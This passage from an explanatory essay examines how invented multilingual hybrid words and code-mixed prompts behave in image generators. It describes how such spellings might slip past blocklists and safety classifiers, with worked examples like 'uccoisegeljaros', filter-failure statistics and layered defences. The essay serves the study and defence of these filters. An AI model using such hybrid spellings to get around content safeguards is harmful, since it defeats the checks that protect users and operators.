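Here e(A) and e(B) are the embeddings of the two nouns in the phrase "a photo of a …", and r is a number between 0.1 and 0.9. Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew ten pictures from each mixture. The team counted a pair as blended if CLIP judged that at least two of the ten showed both concepts. 62% of pairs passed at the midpoint, and 39% passed across all mixing ratios. "Calf" and "cave" gave a calf in a cave, while "armour" and "spider" gave what looked like armoured spiders.

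This experiment mixed embeddings rather than spellings. It shows that Stable Diffusion can often make a picture from a point between two concepts, but it doesn't show that a spliced word is encoded as such a point. Matsuhira and colleagues later tested 242 invented words, many of which produced blends, but for that test they replaced Stable Diffusion's text encoder with one based on sound. The result therefore doesn't apply to what happens when a user types an invented word.

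Macaronic words should be an easier case than calves and caves because their source words all mean the same thing. A point between *uccelli* and *oiseaux* should still represent birds. Versions of CLIP are freely available, so it is easy to check whether "uccoisegeljaros" falls at such a point by comparing its embedding with those of its source words and of control strings that look equally foreign. Millière's paper does not report this comparison.

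### From tokens to words

Research on newer generators suggests that word pieces and whole words both matter, because the text encoder combines tokens into something like a word meaning. In *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*, Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026) removed information from the text embeddings of Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 and FLUX.2.

In one version, they replaced each token's embedding with its average over many unrelated sentences. The model received the pieces but not the words those pieces formed, so "housework" and "workhouse" became the same two tokens, "house" and "work". In most tests, an AI judge rated the resulting pictures at least as good as the normal ones in more than 40% of comparisons, though usually in less than half. In another version, they averaged each token's embedding only over sentences where the token belonged to the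 same word. That raised the figure above 50% for most models and sets of prompts.

Separate tokens thus carry much of the meaning, and their combination adds to it. *Follow the Flow* (2025) likewise found that a single token can represent a whole word or phrase after the encoder has processed the prompt. Both studies used existing words. An invented word has no established meaning for the encoder to recover, so neither study shows how well the encoder combines pieces it has never seen together.

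Older models may also behave differently. When Spingarn and colleagues limited Stable Diffusion 2.1 to embeddings with word meanings and word order but no other context, its pictures held up in only 0.2% of comparisons.

FLUX.2 now processes prompts with Qwen3, a large language model, instead of CLIP, so how language models handle invented words is also relevant. Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudowords as probes*, gave five large language models, though not Qwen3, a test that Italian speakers had taken earlier. Each question asked which of two invented words was closer in meaning to a real Italian word.

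A much simpler program, fastText, which represents a word by all its overlapping letter sequences, agreed with people's choices 66% of the time. The language models agreed between 49% and 59% of the time, and only one of their ten results was significantly above chance. That result came from Minerva, the only language model trained mainly on Italian, so a lack of Italian training may partly explain the others' low agreement.

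Chen and colleagues suggest tokenization as another cause. GPT-4o's tokenizer splits "glitter" into "gl" and "itter", which keeps together the "gl" that suggests light, but splits "glisten" into "g" and "listen". If image generators have the same limitation, the look of a word can affect the picture only when the tokenizer keeps the relevant letters together.

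## What invented words mean for prompt filters

A text encoder can respond to a hybrid because it processes the word in pieces. A blocklist, a list of forbidden words that software checks each prompt against, normally matches whole words. Millière saw this difference as a possible safety problem.

### What a blocklist checks

Suppose a company wanted to stop its image generator from drawing birds, so it made a list of blocked words containing "bird", "birds" and their translations. The software would convert each prompt to lower case, split it at spaces and punctuation marks, and look up every word in the list. It would reject "a bird on a branch" but accept "uccoisegeljaros", which is not on the list.

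A stricter filter also searches for forbidden words inside longer ones, which would catch some invented words. DALL-E 2 drew flying insects for "flyosus wingensis", which contains both "fly" and "wing", and Millière thought blocklists might stop names of this kind more easily. But a filter that blocks any word containing "wing" will also reject "drawing". His hybrid for "firefighter", "feuerpompbomber", contains "bomber", so a filter could reject it even though the subject is harmless.

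The stricter filter would still accept "uccoisegeljaros", because none of the four source words appears there in full. Blocking fragments such as "oise" and "gel" would stop it, but would also block ordinary words such as "tortoise", "noise" and "angel". Searching for near matches would catch some hybrids. For example, "oisvogajaro" ends in "gajaro", which is one letter away from *pájaro* if the software ignores accents. The company could also block each hybrid it learns about, but the list might become long, since Millière made three for birds alone.

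### A risk "in principle"

Millière wrote that macaronic prompting could "in principle" be an "easy and seemingly reliable way" to get around blocklists, and that researchers should systematically investigate it as a threat to commercial image generators. His paper doesn't report testing it against a filter. OpenAI's service screened prompts in 2022, but he asked it for permitted subjects such as birds and butterflies, so the ordinary word "bird" would also have passed.

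In one passage he says more definitely that prompts containing hybrids "will not trigger" filters based on blocklists, provided the hybrids disguise the forbidden concepts well enough. This is true almost by definition for a list of exact words. But for an attack to work, the string must also make the model draw the forbidden subject, and success with birds doesn't establish that it would. OpenAI had removed the most explicit content from DALL-E 2's training data, so the model may have associated word pieces less strongly with that content than with birds.

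Millière acknowledged that someone who knows the source languages well enough should be able to work out a hybrid's meaning. A reader of German and Spanish can easily find *Schmetterling* and *mariposa* in "maripofarterling". A human moderator could therefore recognise a hybrid that the software had missed, but only if the moderator saw it. Hybrids built from lesser-known languages would be harder to recognise, but image generators also tend to handle those languages less well.

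In January 2026, Ye and colleagues reported that cross-language hybrid words defeated several text filters on open models, as well as defences that remove a concept from the model.

### Whole words from two languages

A prompt filter can also be a classifier trained on examples of acceptable and unacceptable text. It can reject a prompt that contains no listed word, but it may perform badly in languages that were rare in its training data.

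*Going PLACES* (Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) looked for this weakness in prompts that mix whole words from different languages. More than 500 participants at universities in Ghana, Nigeria and the Indian states of Karnataka and Punjab wrote the prompts. For each prompt, they saw twelve pictures from several image generators and submitted any they considered harmful. The resulting dataset, PLACES, has 26,139 pairs of prompts and pictures. Its prompts include ordinary code-mixing such as "some group of dabbobi in their ranch", where "dabbobi" is Hausa for "animals".

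The team ran the code-mixed prompts through two Google classifiers: ShieldGemma, which flags harmful text, and Perspective API, which scores text for toxicity. They then translated the non-English parts into English with Google Translate and ran the prompts again.

| Verdict | ShieldGemma | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|
| Safe in both versions | 92.97% | 74.10% |
| Unsafe in English, safe as written | 2.13% | 5.27% |
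| Safe in English, unsafe as written | 1.57% | 4.97% |
| Unsafe in both versions | 3.33% | 15.66% |

Rastogi and colleagues emphasise the prompts that passed as written but failed in English. They give these as a share of all the prompts that failed in English:

ShieldGemma: 2.13 ÷ (2.13 + 3.33) = 39%

Perspective API: 5.27 ÷ (5.27 + 15.66) = 25%

They conclude that code-mixed prompts can circumvent safety filters. For individual prompts this is right, but the errors ran in both directions at similar rates. Of the prompts that failed as written, the share that passed in English was:

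ShieldGemma: 1.57 ÷ (1.57 + 3.33) = 32%

Perspective API: 4.97 ÷ (4.97 + 15.66) = 24%

The classifiers flagged slightly fewer mixed-language prompts as written than in English translation. ShieldGemma flagged 4.9% as written and 5.5% in translation, and Perspective API flagged 20.6% and 20.9%. If mixing languages generally hid harmful content, these gaps should be much larger. About a fifth of the roughly 20,500 different prompts in PLACES switch languages within a sentence. If the test covered all of those, ShieldGemma flagged about 88 only in translation and about 65 only as written. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time, and could easily produce the gap for Perspective API.

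Both classifiers may just be sensitive to wording, which would explain the results more simply. One prompt passed with the word "masjid" and failed with "mosque", while another failed with the Hausa word for "rope" and passed with the English one. Machine translation also adds errors, because a mistranslated word changes the prompt's meaning. Rewording some of the English prompts in English would have shown how often wording alone changes the verdict.

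These prompts also contained real words, which a classifier may have seen in training. It has probably never seen a particular hybrid, but it might still recognize one. If it works with subword tokens, it might also associate the pieces of *uccelli* and *oiseaux* with birds. A hybrid gets past the classifier only if the generator has learned the association and the classifier hasn't. PLACES can't show how often that happens.

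### Four defences

Millière proposed several defences, the first of which is to remove all pictures of a subject from the training data, so that the model has little to associate with any spelling of its name. But he cautioned that a good model can combine innocuous things into an offensive scene. For example, removing every photograph of a lizard eating a butterfly would probably not have prevented DALL-E 2's picture of that scene, because the model would still have learned what lizards, butterflies and eating look like.

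His most radical proposal was to reject every prompt containing a word that isn't in a comprehensive multilingual dictionary. This would block both hybrid words and the invented species names used in evocative prompting. He pointed out that it would also reject many proper names and typing errors. Urdu speakers could not use "floweron" in a prompt, because few dictionaries would list it.

A dictionary check would not catch real words that have an indirect effect. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* describes "visual synonyms", innocent words for things that look like prohibited content. An early version of DALL-E 3 was vulnerable to them, and OpenAI saw this as evidence of a weakness in classifiers that check only the prompt.

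Millière's other two proposals are to check the finished picture instead of the prompt. One uses a dedicated image classifier. If "uccoisegeljaros" and "birds" produce the same kind of picture, the classifier should treat both the same way. Changing the spelling doesn't help the user, because a hybrid is only useful if it produces the forbidden picture, which the classifier examines.

The other proposal converts the picture back into concepts and checks those against a blocklist. A model like CLIP can do this by comparing the picture's embedding with those of words. The usual measure of how well a picture x matches a word w is cosine similarity:

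similarity(x, w) = e(x) · e(w) ÷ (‖e(x)‖ ‖e(w)‖)

Here e(x) and e(w) are the two embeddings, and the vertical bars denote their lengths. The software finds the most similar words and checks whether they are on the blocklist. For the "uccoisegeljaros" pictures, "bird" should be near the top. A company could reuse its existing blocklist, but the list would still have gaps. If the closest words were "sparrow" and "feather" and the list contained only "bird", the filter would allow the picture.

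Image checks can also make mistakes. Millière cites an experiment in which researchers stuck a paper label reading "ipod" on an apple, and a model that matches images with text misclassified the apple. Other errors come from disagreement about what counts as harmful. Some Nigerian participants in PLACES objected to a picture of a cat's eye because of an association between cats and witchcraft. Rastogi and colleagues found that existing image-safety classifiers did not match participants' judgements well. Checking the picture also takes more computation than checking the prompt, because the generator has to make the picture first.

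Using several checks reduces the number of errors that reach the user. Suppose a prompt filter misses 10% of harmful requests, an image classifier misses 10% of harmful pictures, and their errors are independent. Then 1% get past both. If a hybrid word always passed the prompt filter, this would rise to 10%, and the image classifier would still catch the other 90%.

### The checks that developers use

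When Millière wrote his paper, OpenAI refused to generate images if its filters found a likely policy violation in a prompt or an uploaded picture, and it also used automated and human monitoring. The company had been adjusting these safeguards since the spring, and its *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022) mentions improved text filters. OpenAI's summary of the safeguards doesn't specify whether the text filters were word lists, trained classifiers or both, or whether the monitoring could stop a picture before the user saw it. It is therefore unclear how much DALL-E 2 relied on the kind of filter Millière had in mind.

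With DALL-E 3 in 2023, OpenAI put a language model in front of the image generator. ChatGPT wrote the image prompts and could refuse requests, and classifiers also checked the prompts. In March 2025, OpenAI released the image generator built into GPT-4o. *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) describes its safeguards, which included refusals by the chat model and blocking of both prompts and finished pictures.

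OpenAI tested these safeguards on thousands of conversations in which outside testers had tried to defeat them. With only the two kinds of blocking, 4.5% of the results violated OpenAI's policies. Adding the chat model's refusals reduced this to 2.9% but raised the share of acceptable requests that the system refused from 5.9% to 14.4%.

ChatGPT Images 2.5, from September 2026, has a similar sequence of checks. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a large language model first checks whether the request violates policy. A second model, trained by OpenAI to reason about the intent of prompts, then examines all the text and images that go into the generator, as well as the finished picture. OpenAI tested both versions of the generator, Sunburst and Flare, with difficult prompts it had designed to produce prohibited images, and compared them with the previous release.

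| Generator | Safe picture | Blocked | Prohibited picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% |

The differences in the last column are small enough to be chance. Its percentages are also lower than they would be if OpenAI had counted only the prompts that needed blocking, because about three-quarters of the prompts led to a safe picture anyway. If every blocked prompt would otherwise have produced a prohibited picture, Sunburst's safeguards missed about one in 21. Some categories are also small. Neither version showed a prohibited picture in the extremism category, but the percentages there fit a test of only 39 prompts, and a true failure rate of 7% could produce no failures in 39 attempts.

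OpenAI doesn't mention invented words or mixed languages in its account of the test. A language model might recognise a hybrid more easily than a blocklist would, since it was trained on text in many languages, and in Gonzalez's trial Gemini split some meaningless strings into meaningful parts. But the five language models that Chen and colleagues tested were poor at judging the meaning of invented Italian words. If the language model misses a hybrid, the check on the finished picture still applies.

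Google publishes less about its filters. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026) lists filtering of the training data, several kinds of safety training and "safety filtering" in the product, but doesn't specify whether the filters examine prompts, pictures or both. At least one Google filter seems to apply to pictures. Someone in the lingerie trade complained on Google's developer forum, in a post titled *Possible regression in IMAGE_SAFETY filtering for Nano Banana Pro*, that Google's image generator had begun to reject ordinary product photographs.

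That is one person's complaint, but even rare false alarms affect many people on a large service. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that people create 4 billion images a week with the company's tools. Wrongly blocking one in a thousand would reject about 4 million images a week.
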